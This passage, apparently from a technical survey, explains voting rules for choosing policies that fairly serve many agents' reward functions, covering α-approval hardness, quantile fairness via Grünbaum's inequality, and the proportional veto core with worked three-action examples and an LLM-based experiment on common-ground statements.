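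For α up to 1/e (about 0.368), the centroid argument for quantile fairness shows that there is always a policy everyone approves, so finding a winner is easy if one can compute volumes. The hardness proofs cover α above 0.732, so neither argument settles the general problem between these values.

Rough approximation is easy for any fixed α below 1. Each agent approves a share 1 − α of the polytope's volume, so a uniformly drawn policy has n(1 − α) approvals on average, and no policy can have more than n. At α = 0.9, repeated draws soon find a policy with at least about a tenth of the maximum. This method gives no guarantee at α = 1, so it does not contradict the much stronger hardness result for plurality.

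Approval voting is a version of the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which is to satisfy as many as possible of a list of linear inequalities that can't all hold at once. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, report that this problem is NP-hard but that an efficient algorithm can always satisfy at least half the maximum number. In approval voting, each agent contributes one inequality, J_i(π) ≥ F_i⁻¹(α). The guarantee of one half does not carry over, because a policy must also satisfy all the constraints of the polytope. The result for plurality shows that these mandatory constraints can rule out any constant-factor guarantee.

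Checking which pairs of agents are compatible isn't enough to find the winner. In the three-action example at α = 0.6, every pair of agents can approve a common policy, but no policy has the approval of all three. A theorem that Amaldi and colleagues use implies that, in a polytope of d dimensions, a minimal group of agents who can't all approve one policy has at most d + 1 members. This limit is three in the triangle and 1,216 in the warehouse polytope.

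Problems with few agents or few dimensions remain manageable. With ten agents, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, and a linear program can check whether each group has a policy that all its members approve. In two dimensions, each agent's threshold is a line. A hundred lines cut the triangle into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 pieces, and the same agents approve every policy inside a given piece.

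The number of pieces grows roughly as n^d, so this method is impractical in high dimension. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves that deciding whether a given number of the inequalities in a linear system can hold at once is W[1]-hard with respect to the number of variables. This is strong evidence that every exact algorithm for the general problem has a running time that includes a power of n that grows with the dimension. The theorem allows arbitrary inequalities, so it doesn't directly cover thresholds that all come from one value of α.

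### The approval program

To find winners in practice, Alamdari and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program. They first compute each agent's threshold F_i⁻¹(α) by binary search. The program then has one variable a_i per agent, which must be 0 or 1, and it looks for a policy π in the occupancy polytope that will

maximise a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n

subject to a_i · F_i⁻¹(α) ≤ J_i(π) for every agent i

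If a_i is 1, agent i's return must reach its threshold. If a_i is 0, the return only has to be at least 0, which is always true after rescaling. Without rescaling, the program could fail when all rewards are penalties, as in the warehouse problem, because every return would be negative. The approval program is much smaller than the Borda program, which needs 1/ε of these yes-or-no variables per agent.

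A solver usually begins by letting each a_i take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program and an upper bound on the number of approvals. In the three-action example at α = 0.9, the sum of the a_i can't exceed 1.5/0.776, or about 1.93. The number of approvals is a whole number, so this bound alone proves that no policy has two. At α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.684 and the bound is 2.19, which leaves two approvals possible. The solver then has to fix some variables at 0 or 1 and solve the program again, until it has ruled out every pair.

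Small errors in the thresholds can change the result. If an estimate puts the return needed at α = ½ at 0.501 instead of 0.5, the highest number of approvals falls from three to two and the uniform policy loses. A small error in volume rank changes a Borda score only slightly, but under approval voting it can remove an agent's approval.

### Choosing among tied winners

Often infinitely many policies tie for the most approvals, and some of them may be wasteful. In the example with the useless action D, a policy might give D a 5% probability and divide the rest equally among A, B and C. Each agent then gets a return of 0.475, with a volume rank of about 0.71. At α = 0.7, all three agents approve this policy, although each would do better without D.

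Alamdari and colleagues therefore choose a Pareto optimal policy among the winners. One way is to maximise the sum of all agents' returns while keeping every approving agent at or above its threshold. The result is Pareto optimal because any policy that was at least as good for everyone and better for someone would also meet these thresholds and have a larger sum.

Breaking ties by the sum of returns brings back the comparison between agents that approval voting avoided. At α = 0.9 in the three-action example, 30% of the triangle is tied, and the sum of returns is the same everywhere. If the rewards are not rescaled, doubling agent 1's rewards makes the tie-break choose A, and doubling agent 2's makes it choose B, as happened when the rewards were added up. Doubling doesn't change the approvals, so the units of the rewards determine which agent gets its favourite policy.

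Rescaling the returns removes the dependence on units, but the sum still gives equal weight to every agent's distance from worst to best return. This weighting can affect the result more when more policies tie. Alamdari and colleagues note that α-approval with this tie-break approaches the utilitarian rule as α approaches 0, because at 0 every agent approves every policy and the sum alone determines the result.

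The published program fixes which agents approve before using the sum to break ties. At α = 0.9 in the three-action example, the solver might return agent 1, 2 or 3 as the only approving agent, and the tie-break would then consider only the policies in that agent's top tenth. The choice of agent would depend on the solver. To base this choice on the sum as well, one could fix only the number of approvals and solve a second mixed-integer program.

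Choosing the tied policies with the highest volume Borda score also guarantees Pareto optimality, because the score rises whenever one agent gains and none loses. At α = 0.68, this method selects (¼, ¾, 0) and its rotations. Unlike adding returns, it uses only the agents' rankings, but it makes the final step as difficult as finding a Borda winner.

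## Quantile fairness

In the three-action example, the volume Borda rule gives one agent a policy that it ranks above only 3% of the polytope. Quantile fairness sets a minimum for every agent. A policy π is q-quantile fair when

F_i(J_i(π)) ≥ q for every agent i

At q = 0.4, for example, each agent must find the policy at least as good as 40% of all policies by volume. This is the same as requiring every agent's approval at α = q. The question is how large q can be while still guaranteeing that a fair policy exists for every set of reward functions.

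### Origin in the division of goods

*Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) introduced quantile fairness for dividing m indivisible goods among n agents. Each agent compares its bundle with a random bundle that contains each good independently with probability 1/n. A bundle is q-quantile fair if it is at least as good as the random one with probability at least q. Agents can value combinations of goods in any way, as long as an extra good never makes a bundle worse.

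No method can guarantee a q above (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1). If only n − 1 goods have any value, some agent receives none of them, and a random bundle contains none of them with exactly this probability. The limit is ½ for two agents and 4/9 for three, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as n grows.

A counting argument gives a lower bound of 1/n. If each of the n agents rejects fewer than 1/n of the possible allocations, at least one allocation is acceptable to everyone. This settles the case of two agents at ½, but the bound approaches zero as the number of agents grows.

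Babichenko and colleagues showed that q = 1/(2e), or about 0.184, is possible for any number of agents if a version of the Erdős matching conjecture is true. The original conjecture, from 1965, concerns the largest collection of k-element subsets of a given set that doesn't include n subsets with no overlap. According to the conjecture, one of two collections is always largest:

- all subsets that contain at least one of n − 1 chosen elements;
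- all subsets of a chosen group of kn − 1 elements.

The "rainbow" version states that if each of n collections is larger than this maximum, one can pick a subset from each so that no two overlap. If each collection consists of the bundles that one agent accepts, these subsets give every agent an acceptable bundle.

The proof uses bundles of about m/n goods. If each agent rejects less than about 1/e of these, the conjecture implies that a fair allocation exists. About half of random bundles have at most m/n goods, and an agent rejects smaller bundles at least as often as larger ones. An agent who rejects less than 1/(2e) of random bundles therefore rejects less than 1/e of those with m/n goods.

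*Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) removes this factor of two by making the random bundle slightly smaller on average and adding many worthless goods, so that the bundle almost always stays within the size limit. The rainbow conjecture then implies q = 1/e, which matches the upper limit.

They also used a weaker comparison to prove a result that needs no conjecture. The random bundle now contains each good with probability c/n, and an agent's own bundle must be at least as good as the random one with probability e^(−c). This is possible for c = 1/250 with any number of agents and for c = 1/10 with sufficiently many. At c = 1/10, the agent's bundle must be at least as good as the random bundle about 90% of the time, but the random bundle contains on average only a tenth of an equal share of the goods.

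The Erdős matching conjecture remains open in general. *Erdős Matching (Conjecture) Theorem* (Mishra, 2026) claims a full proof of the original version, but later work still describes it as open for sets of five or more elements. *A Proof of the Erdős Matching Conjecture for Large Matchings* (Chi, Sun and Wang, 2026) proves it for any fixed set size when the number of disjoint sets is large enough. Fair division instead requires a result for a fixed number of agents and bundles of any size, and it also requires the rainbow version when agents' preferences differ.

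### Grünbaum's inequality

For policies, Alamdari and colleagues obtain 1/e without relying on a conjecture. The set of policies is convex, so the average of all policies, which is the centroid of the occupancy polytope, is also a policy. An agent's return is linear in the occupancy measure, so its return from the centroid is its mean return over random policies. The centroid's volume rank is therefore the probability that a random policy's return is no higher than the mean.

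That probability can be below ½, but an inequality proved by Branko Grünbaum limits how far. If a flat cut passes through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions, each side contains at least a fraction

(d/(d + 1))^d

of the volume. The fraction is ½ for d = 1, 4/9 for d = 2 and 27/64 for d = 3, and it decreases towards 1/e.

*Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures* (2025) describes the result as essentially a consequence of Brunn's concavity principle, which also gives the return distribution a single peak. The principle is that, for d of at least 2, a slice's width, measured by the (d − 1)th root of its volume, is a concave function of its position. The proof reshapes the body into a cone without changing the volume on either side of the cut. Here "down" means the direction of lower returns.

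1. Replace the part below the cut with a cone of the same volume, with its base at the cut and its tip pointing down. The width of a cone shrinks to zero in a straight line, while the width of the original part is concave. The cone is therefore narrower near the cut and reaches further down, unless the original part was already a cone. This moves volume down.
2. Extend the sides of the cone upwards beyond the cut until the added part has the same volume as the original upper part. By concavity, the original body could not widen faster than this extension. The new upper part is therefore at least as wide at every height and no taller, so volume again moves down or stays where it is.

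The centroid of the finished cone is therefore at or below the cut. In a cone of height h, a fraction (x/h)^d of the volume lies within a distance x of the tip, measured along the height. The centroid is at x = h · d/(d + 1), so the fraction of the cone below it is (d/(d + 1))^d. At least this fraction lies below the cut, and the same is true of the original body because the reshaping did not change the fraction below the cut. Turning the body upside down proves the same bound for the other side.

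Only cones reach the bound, as *An improved stability result for Grünbaum's inequality* (2024) notes. A triangle counts as a cone in two dimensions.

### The 1/e guarantee

The theorem for policies follows in three steps. Let ℓ be the number of state-action pairs.

1. An agent's slice through the centroid is a flat cut, so Grünbaum's inequality gives the centroid a volume rank of at least (d/(d + 1))^d, where d is the dimension of the polytope.
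2. The occupancies of the ℓ pairs add up to 1, so d is at most ℓ − 1.
3. The bound decreases as d grows, so the volume rank is at least ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), which is always above 1/e.

Using the polytope's actual dimension can give a slightly better guarantee. The two-state example has four state-action pairs, for which the formula gives 27/64, or about 0.42. But its polytope is a triangle, which is two-dimensional, so the guarantee is 4/9, or about 0.44. In the warehouse problem, both versions give about 0.368.

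The centroid depends only on the states, actions and transition probabilities, so the same policy meets the guarantee for any number of agents, even if their rewards are unknown. With two agents, the counting argument for goods gives a stronger guarantee. If each agent rejects less than half of the polytope by volume, some policies remain, so a ½-quantile fair policy exists.

Large groups can do much better than 1/n because of the shape of the regions that agents reject. An agent who rejects the policies it ranks lowest cuts off one side of the polytope with a flat slice, and any number of agents can each cut off just under 1/e of the volume this way without removing the centroid. If agents could reject regions of any shape, ten agents who each rejected a tenth of the polytope could together reject all of it.

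The argument holds for both rewards and penalties, because adding a constant to an agent's rewards leaves its slices unchanged. This symmetry does not extend to dividing items, where Babichenko and colleagues found that no constant q works for chores, which agents would rather not receive.

### Correcting the tightness example

Alamdari and colleagues also state that the bound is the best possible for every ℓ. Their example has one state, ℓ actions and ℓ agents, each of whom receives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the others. Under any policy, some agent's action has probability at most 1/ℓ. They calculate the volume of the policies that give this agent a return of at least 1/ℓ, but their definition of quantile fairness uses the volume of the policies that give the agent no higher a return than the chosen policy does.

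With three actions, the policies that give action A a probability of at least ⅓ form a triangle with one corner at A and sides ⅔ as long as those of the full triangle. This smaller triangle has (⅔)² = 4/9 of the full area, so an agent who likes only A gives the uniform policy a volume rank of 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. The same is true of the other two agents. The uniform policy is therefore 5/9-quantile fair, which exceeds the 4/9 claimed as the maximum for any policy in this example.

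The example works if the rewards are reversed, so that each agent receives 0 for one action and 1 for the others. Some action must have a probability of at least ⅓, so the agent who dislikes it has a return of at most ⅔. The policies with a return of at most ⅔ for that agent are those that give the disliked action a probability of at least ⅓. They form the same small triangle, so the agent's volume rank is at most 4/9. The uniform policy gives all three agents exactly this rank.

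| Agents' rewards | F(v) | Return from uniform policy | Volume rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One liked action each | 1 − (1 − v)² | ⅓ | 5/9 |
| Three-action example | S-shaped | ½ | ½ |
| One disliked action each | v² | ⅔ | 4/9 |

For ℓ actions, the small region is a copy of the (ℓ − 1)-dimensional polytope with sides (ℓ − 1)/ℓ times as long. Its share of the volume is therefore ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1), which equals the bound in the theorem. The theorem is therefore correct, including the claim that the bound can't be improved, but the example needs disliked actions instead of liked ones.

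The table also shows that a higher return can come with a lower volume rank. The agents with one disliked action have the highest return and the lowest volume rank, because most policies give them a high return. With ten actions, the uniform policy gives each such agent 90% of its maximum return, but a volume rank of only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

### The max-quantile algorithm

The centroid can be a poor choice because it doesn't depend on the agents' preferences. Suppose we again add the useless action D to the three-action example. The centroid then gives D a probability of ¼, and each agent gets a return of 0.375 and a volume rank of about 0.53. Dividing the probability equally among A, B and C instead gives each agent a return of ½ and a volume rank of ¾.

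Alamdari and colleagues therefore look for the highest q that some policy can reach. For any given q, they find the return F_i⁻¹(q) that each agent needs, and a linear program checks whether a policy in the polytope satisfies

J_i(π) ≥ F_i⁻¹(q) for every agent i

If a policy meets the requirements for one value of q, it also meets them for every lower value, so binary search finds the highest. In the three-action example, the returns always add up to 1.5, which makes the check simple:

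| q tested | Return each agent needs | Total needed | Possible? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.500 | yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.646 | 1.939 | no | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 0.567 | 1.701 | no | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 0.5625 | 0.532 | 1.597 | no | 0.5 to 0.5625 |

The search converges to q = ½, where each agent needs a return of ½. Only the uniform policy gives every agent that return, so the algorithm selects it. If several policies reach the highest q, Alamdari and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum of returns, as they do for approval voting.

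Given accurate volume ranks, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. It must satisfy every agent, so unlike the approval program, it doesn't have to choose which ones to satisfy. It uses each F_i only to set a threshold, so the S-shape of F_i doesn't cause the difficulty that it does for the Borda count.

The max-quantile search is also less sensitive to small errors than approval voting, where overestimating the required return by 0.001 was enough to make the uniform policy lose at α = ½. With the same error for every agent, the search stops at q ≈ 0.498 instead of ½ but still selects the uniform policy.

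### Approximating the Borda score

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a q-quantile fair policy also has at least a fraction q of the highest Borda score. With n agents, such a policy scores at least qn because each agent contributes at least q, and no policy can score more than n. The centroid therefore achieves at least 1/e of the highest score.

The actual ratio is often higher, because a score of n would require every agent to get its favourite policy. In the three-action example, the theorem guarantees half of the best score, but the uniform policy achieves about 92% of it (1.5/1.625).

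| Agents' rewards | Highest q | Score of max-quantile policy | Best Borda score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One liked action each | 5/9 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 1 |
| Three-action example | ½ | 1.5 | 1.625 | 0.92 |
| One disliked action each | 4/9 | 1.333 | 2 | 0.67 |

The constant 1/e in the theorem's guarantee can't be improved for the max-quantile rule, because the last case comes arbitrarily close to it as the number of actions grows. Suppose there are ℓ actions and ℓ agents, each of whom dislikes a different action. Always choosing the same action gives ℓ − 1 agents a volume rank of 1 and the remaining agent 0, for a score of ℓ − 1. The max-quantile policy is uniform and scores ℓ · ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1). The ratio of the second score to the first is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 2), which is about 0.43 for ten agents and approaches 1/e as ℓ grows.

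In that ten-agent case, the policy with the higher Borda score gives one agent its worst possible result to raise the other nine from 90% to 100% of their maximum return.

### The 64% majority rule

Voting theorists had already used Grünbaum's inequality in a similar way, applying it to a population of voters instead of the set of policies. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that requiring a 64% majority to change the status quo eliminates voting cycles when voters' attitudes are similar enough. They defined similarity by restricting both individual preferences and their distribution. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, generalised these conditions and showed that no alternative can defeat the mean voter's favourite outcome under the 64% rule.

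In a simple case, the voters' ideal points are spread evenly over a convex region, and each voter prefers whichever alternative is closer to their ideal point. Suppose the status quo is the region's centroid. The voters who prefer a given proposal all lie on the proposal's side of the hyperplane halfway between it and the status quo. The centroid is not on that side, so by Grünbaum's inequality the side contains at most 1 − 1/e of the voters, or about 63.2%. No proposal can therefore win 64% of the vote against the status quo.

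The condition on the distribution of voters is essential. The three isolated agents in the three-action example are not an evenly spread population, and their majority cycle remains under the rule because two votes out of three is more than 64%.

A similar argument works for policies if the population is large and its reward functions are spread evenly over a convex set. The agents who prefer one policy to another again lie on one side of a flat cut, this time through the space of reward functions. Let π be an optimal policy for the mean reward function. An agent with the mean reward function would not prefer any alternative to π, so at most 63.2% of the population can prefer a given alternative. The mean and the sum of the reward functions rank policies the same way, so maximizing the sum would produce a policy that no 64% majority could replace.

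This result still depends on the scales of the rewards, because rescaling them can change the mean reward function, and the rescaled reward functions may not be evenly spread over a convex set. Quantile fairness does not require the agents' reward functions to be spread this way, because the convex body in its proof is the occupancy polytope, which does not depend on the rewards.

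## The proportional veto core

Quantile fairness protects each agent individually, regardless of how many agents agree. Suppose there is one state, and nine agents want action A while a tenth wants action B. If a policy chooses A with probability a, its volume rank is a for each of the nine and 1 − a for the tenth. The max-quantile policy is a = ½, just as it would be with one agent on each side. The volume Borda score is 9a + (1 − a), so the Borda rule always chooses A. The proportional veto core gives each group influence in proportion to its size, and here it selects a = 0.9.

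### Moulin's principle on a finite list

Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981 that a coalition with a given share of the voters should be able to veto the same share of the candidates. With n voters and m candidates, a coalition T blocks candidate c if there is a set B of candidates such that every member of T prefers everything in B to c, and

|B|/m > 1 − |T|/n

In effect, the coalition vetoes every candidate outside B, so the winner must come from B. The proportional veto core is the set of candidates that no coalition blocks. Moulin proved that it always contains at least one candidate.

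*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) begins with an example of 100 voters, of whom 60 rank three candidates a, b, c from best to worst and 40 rank them b, c, a. A majority ranks a first, but the other 40 voters can block a. They all prefer b and c to a, and those two are ⅔ of the candidates, which is more than 1 − 0.4, the share of voters outside the group. All 100 voters prefer b to c, so together they block c. The 60 prefer only a to b, and ⅓ is less than 1 − 0.6, so they cannot block b, which is the only candidate in the core.

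Because the inequality is strict, adding one candidate to a finite list can change the core a lot, which doesn't happen when alternatives are measured by volume. With 100 voters and 100 candidates, a single voter can't block anything, because blocking would take more than 99% of the list and the other 99 candidates make up exactly 99%. With 101 candidates, each voter can block their last choice. When Ianovski and Kondratev generated rankings at random, the core contained 73% of the candidates on average with 100 candidates and 37% with 101.

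### From candidates to volumes

*Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) gives a continuous version of the proportional veto core. In federated learning, several parties train one model without sharing their data. An earlier method guaranteed each party a share of its best possible result, but only if their utility functions were concave, which is not generally true for neural networks.

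An example from the paper shows why a condition of this kind is necessary. Models are numbers between 0 and 1. For one value of the example's parameter, agent 1 gets positive utility only from models below 0.1, and agent 2 only from models above 0.9. Every model is worthless to at least one of them, so no rule can guarantee both agents any positive fraction of their best result.

Chaudhury and colleagues therefore used ranks, defined by volume in the same way as volume rank. They proved that a core with a small tolerance exists whenever the set of models and the utility functions are measurable, which is a very mild condition. The guarantee can be correspondingly weak. In the example, 90% of models are worthless to agent 1, so even a worthless model has a rank of 0.9 for that agent.

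Alamdari and colleagues applied this definition to the occupancy polytope O. A coalition S blocks a policy π if there is a region O′ of the polytope such that every member of S prefers every policy in O′ to π, and

vol(O′)/vol(O) ≥ 1 − |S|/n + ε

The tolerance ε is between 0 and 1/n. A larger ε makes blocking harder and the core larger. The definition has several consequences:

- A single agent's volume rank for a policy in the core is above 1/n − ε.
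- If a fraction α of the agents have identical preferences, their volume rank is above α − ε. Chaudhury and colleagues also prove a version for similar preferences. If the agents' ranks for any one model never differ by more than δ, each has a rank of at least α − 2ε − 3δ.
- The policies that every agent prefers to a policy in the core fill less than a fraction ε of the polytope.

Suppose nine agents favor A and one favors B. Up to the tolerance, the nine block policies with a below 0.9, and the tenth agent blocks those with a above 0.9. The tenth agent's volume rank for the remaining policies is only about 0.1. Quantile fairness requires at least 1/e, so with a small ε no policy in this example can satisfy both standards.

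The last consequence is a weak form of Pareto optimality. Alamdari and colleagues make the stronger claim that no other policy can raise every agent's return by more than ε, but this does not follow. Suppose every agent has the same 243 favoured actions. A policy with a return of 0.6 is then in the core for ε = 0.01, because hardly any policies are better, yet another policy would give every agent a return of 1. Their algorithm avoids this only because its last step chooses the surviving policy with the largest sum of returns.

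### Testing policies in the three-action example

With three agents and a negligible ε, a single agent blocks any policy if it prefers more than two-thirds of the triangle to that policy. This happens when the policy's volume rank for that agent is below ⅓, or its return is below 1/√6 ≈ 0.408. Two agents together block a policy if the policies they both prefer to it fill more than a third of the triangle.

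| Policy | Volume ranks of agents 1, 2, 3 | Who blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| (¼, ¾, 0) | 0.719, 0.875, 0.031 | agent 3 |
| (½, ⅙, ⅓) | 0.653, 0.222, 0.653 | agent 2 |
| (0.333, 0.153, 0.513) | 0.336, 0.336, 0.795 | agents 1 and 2 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | nobody |

The policy in the first row is a volume Borda winner, and the same test excludes its rotations. The policy in the second row beats the uniform policy by two votes to one, but agent 2 can veto it. Each agent ranks the policy in the third row just high enough that no agent can veto it alone, but agents 1 and 2 can veto it together because they both prefer the same 36% of the triangle to it.

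No coalition can veto the uniform policy. Each agent prefers half of the triangle to it, but a single agent would need to prefer two-thirds to veto it. Agents 1 and 2 both prefer (a, b, c) to the uniform policy only when b > a > c. This is one of six equally likely orders, so they agree on 1/6 of the triangle. Each of the other pairs also agrees on 1/6 of it. No policy is better for all three agents, because their returns always add up to 1.5.

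About 10% of the triangle passes the test for single agents, and the test for pairs removes only small pieces near the corners of that region. The core therefore rules out extreme policies but leaves a wide choice.

The requirement that a coalition agree on the same region is essential. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example in which dropping it leaves no candidate. One voter ranks three candidates a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each voter vetoes their last choice, and together they also veto b, because the first prefers a to it and the second prefers c to it. In the three-action example, dropping the requirement would let any two agents block the uniform policy, since each prefers more than a third of the triangle to it.

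### Cutting away volume one agent at a time

Alamdari and colleagues find a policy in the core with an algorithm from Chaudhury and colleagues. It starts with the whole polytope and gives each agent one turn:

1. Set the size of each cut to δ = 1/n − ε/(n + 1), as a fraction of the original volume.
2. In agent i's turn, use binary search to find the return v_i such that the remaining policies with a return of at most v_i have volume δ. Remove them.
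3. After the last turn, choose the remaining policy with the largest sum of returns.

Each cut is flat, so the remaining region is always a convex polytope. The search takes about log(1/ε) volume computations per agent. After n cuts, a fraction 1 − nδ = nε/(n + 1) of the volume remains. With three agents and ε = 0.01, this is 0.75% of the original polytope, so a slight overestimate of the v_i could remove everything. Alamdari and colleagues warn that the program has to check for this.

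To see why no coalition can block a surviving policy π, suppose that k agents all prefer every policy in a region O′ to π. Each of them kept π, so it removed only policies that it ranks no higher than π, and none of those are in O′. The k pieces they removed do not overlap, because each agent cut from what was left. Their total volume is kδ, so the share of O′ is at most

1 − kδ = 1 − k/n + kε/(n + 1)

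Since k is less than n + 1, this is below the 1 − k/n + ε needed to block π.

The proof works for any order of agents, but the order can change the result. In the three-action example with a negligible ε and the order 1, 2, 3, agent 1 removes all policies that give it a return below 0.408. These include some of agent 2's worst policies, so to remove a full third of the triangle, agent 2 has to remove policies that give it returns up to 0.442. Agent 3 then removes every remaining policy except its favourite, about (0.311, 0.194, 0.495).

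The volume ranks of that policy are 0.33 for agent 1, 0.39 for agent 2 and 0.76 for agent 3. If the order were 2, 3, 1 instead, the ranks would be 0.33 for agent 2, 0.39 for agent 3 and 0.76 for agent 1. Every order gives the agents what the core guarantees them, but the agent who goes last gets most of the benefit beyond that. In this example, the sum of returns is the same for all policies, so the final step cannot even out the result.

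### Vetoing at the same time

The same problem arises with a finite list of alternatives. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, give the simplest case, in which two voters disagree about two candidates and the one who vetoes first gets their preferred candidate.

Ianovski and Kondratev remove the order by letting all voters veto at once, in a rule they call veto by consumption. Every candidate starts with a capacity of 1. Voters "eat" this capacity at the same constant speed, each starting with their least preferred candidate and moving up to the next one when it is gone. The last candidate to disappear wins.

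In the example with 60 and 40 voters, the whole electorate eats one candidate per unit of time. The 60 start on c and finish it at time 1.67, when a third of a is left. The 60 then move on to b, and the 40 finish a at time 2.5. Half of b is left at that point, so everyone eats b until time 3, and b wins.

The winner is always in the core. Suppose k voters could block the winner c with a set B of candidates they all prefer to c. Since c is eaten last, these voters only ever eat c and candidates they rank below it, all of which are outside B. By the end they have eaten mk/n candidates. But the definition of blocking implies that fewer than mk/n candidates are outside B, so this is impossible.

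On the triangle of the three-action example, all three agents could also remove their worst remaining policies simultaneously and at equal speed. Their minimum returns would then rise together until only the uniform policy was left. The core's guarantees would be the same as under sequential cutting, but no agent would gain from its place in the order.

### Weighting the candidates

Kizilkaya and Kempe also generalise the core by giving candidates weights. A coalition then blocks c if the total weight of B, instead of its share of the list, exceeds 1 minus the coalition's share of the voters. Equal weights give Moulin's core. Weighting candidates by their first-place votes moves the rule towards majority power. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) covers the range between these two by weighting each candidate by the number of voters who rank it in their top k.

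Researchers compare these weightings by their distortion. Voters and candidates are points in a space, and voters prefer closer candidates. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio between the winner's total distance from the voters and the lowest total any candidate achieves. No deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3, and first-place weights achieve 3. The distortion of Moulin's core with m candidates is 2m − 1, according to *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026). This grows without limit as m increases, so it doesn't bound the winner's total distance relative to the lowest possible when the alternatives form a continuum.

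Rossi studies a flaw in first-place weights. A candidate who is nobody's first choice has a weight of 0 and can't help block anyone, even a candidate every voter considers worse. Adding a small amount to every weight fixes this. If the amount is small enough given the number of voters, the distortion does not increase.

*Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the core to committees by letting voters partially veto sets of candidates. For a committee of one, the definition reduces to Moulin's.

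### Alternatives known only through samples

The sequential algorithm requires a description of the whole polytope. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. Their alternatives are written statements on political issues, which a language model can generate without limit. An algorithm can sample statements and query voters about them, but it isn't given the distribution of statements or the voters' preferences in advance.

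Their definition of the core measures a blocking set by the probability that a sampled statement falls in it, instead of by its share of volume. They prove that a sampled statement always has a probability of at least ε of falling in the core. The proof resembles sequential cutting, with each voter removing statements whose total probability is (1 − ε)/n.

With ε = 0, the core can be empty. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and everyone prefers larger numbers. Then all voters together block every number, because they all prefer the next one. This cannot happen with policies, because the volume of policies that a coalition prefers to a given policy changes continuously with that policy, and the polytope is closed and bounded. Some policy therefore remains in the core as ε shrinks to 0.

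Because the core has a probability of at least ε, a sample of log(1/δ)/ε statements contains a member of it with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, 60 statements are enough. Identifying that member is harder. The algorithm of Chooi and colleagues samples a set of statements, picks a voter at random, removes that voter's least favourite statement, and repeats this with newly drawn voters until one statement is left. It needs about 1/ε² statements and the same number of questions to voters, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of voters.

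No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Suppose there are only two statements, each the favourite of half the voters. If one statement's probability exceeds ½ by slightly more than ε, only that statement is in the core. Identifying it is like finding out which way a coin is biased, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. A similar argument with slightly unequal groups of voters shows that about 1/ε² questions are also needed.

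The constants in the paper's formula are large. For ε = δ = 0.05, it requires about 48,000 statements, and voters would have to pick their least favourite from sets of up to that size. Asking voters to compare two statements at a time instead would take over a billion comparisons.

Sampling policies can also miss much better ones. If all agents favour the same 243 actions, even the best of 48,000 random policies would be in the core but far from the best available.

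### Comparing voting rules by critical ε

Chooi and colleagues measure how far an alternative is from the core by its critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which no coalition blocks it. Each coalition's value is the share of alternatives that all its members prefer to the given one, plus the coalition's share of the voters, minus 1. The critical ε is the largest of these values, or 0 if none is positive. In the three-action example, the uniform policy has a critical ε of 0. The Borda winner (¼, ¾, 0) has a critical ε of 0.969 + 0.333 − 1 = 0.302, because agent 3 alone prefers 96.9% of policies to it.

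A large electorate has too many coalitions to check one by one. Ianovski and Kondratev showed that a maximum-flow computation can decide in polynomial time whether a candidate is in the core, and Chooi and colleagues extended this method to compute the critical ε on a finite list.

Their experiment covers six political topics, three on which simulated voters felt strongly and three on which they did not. The researchers ran ten replications per topic, each with 100 synthetic personas. The language model gpt-5-mini wrote one statement for each persona and then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. The voting rules received samples of only 20 voters and 20 statements, with four samples per replication. The researchers then computed the critical ε of each winner against all 100 voters and statements.

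| Rule | Mean critical ε, abortion | Range of means, other five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0 to 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 to 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 to 0.0040 |
| Instant-runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050 to 0.0233 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128 to 0.0460 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 to 0.0108 |

Schulze is based on pairwise majorities, and instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Chooi and colleagues included Schulze because the Habermas machine, a system that drafts common-ground statements for groups, uses it to choose between drafts. Veto by consumption, which is designed to find the core, did best, as expected. Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. The conventional rules came out in the same order on real ranking data from PrefLib.

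Most of the differences are small, however. With 100 voters, an ε of 0.01 corresponds to one voter, so on every topic except abortion even a random statement was only about one voter away from the core on average. Having as many statements as voters also made the test lenient, because no voter could block a statement alone. The experiment therefore shows clear differences between the rules only where opinions were sharply divided.

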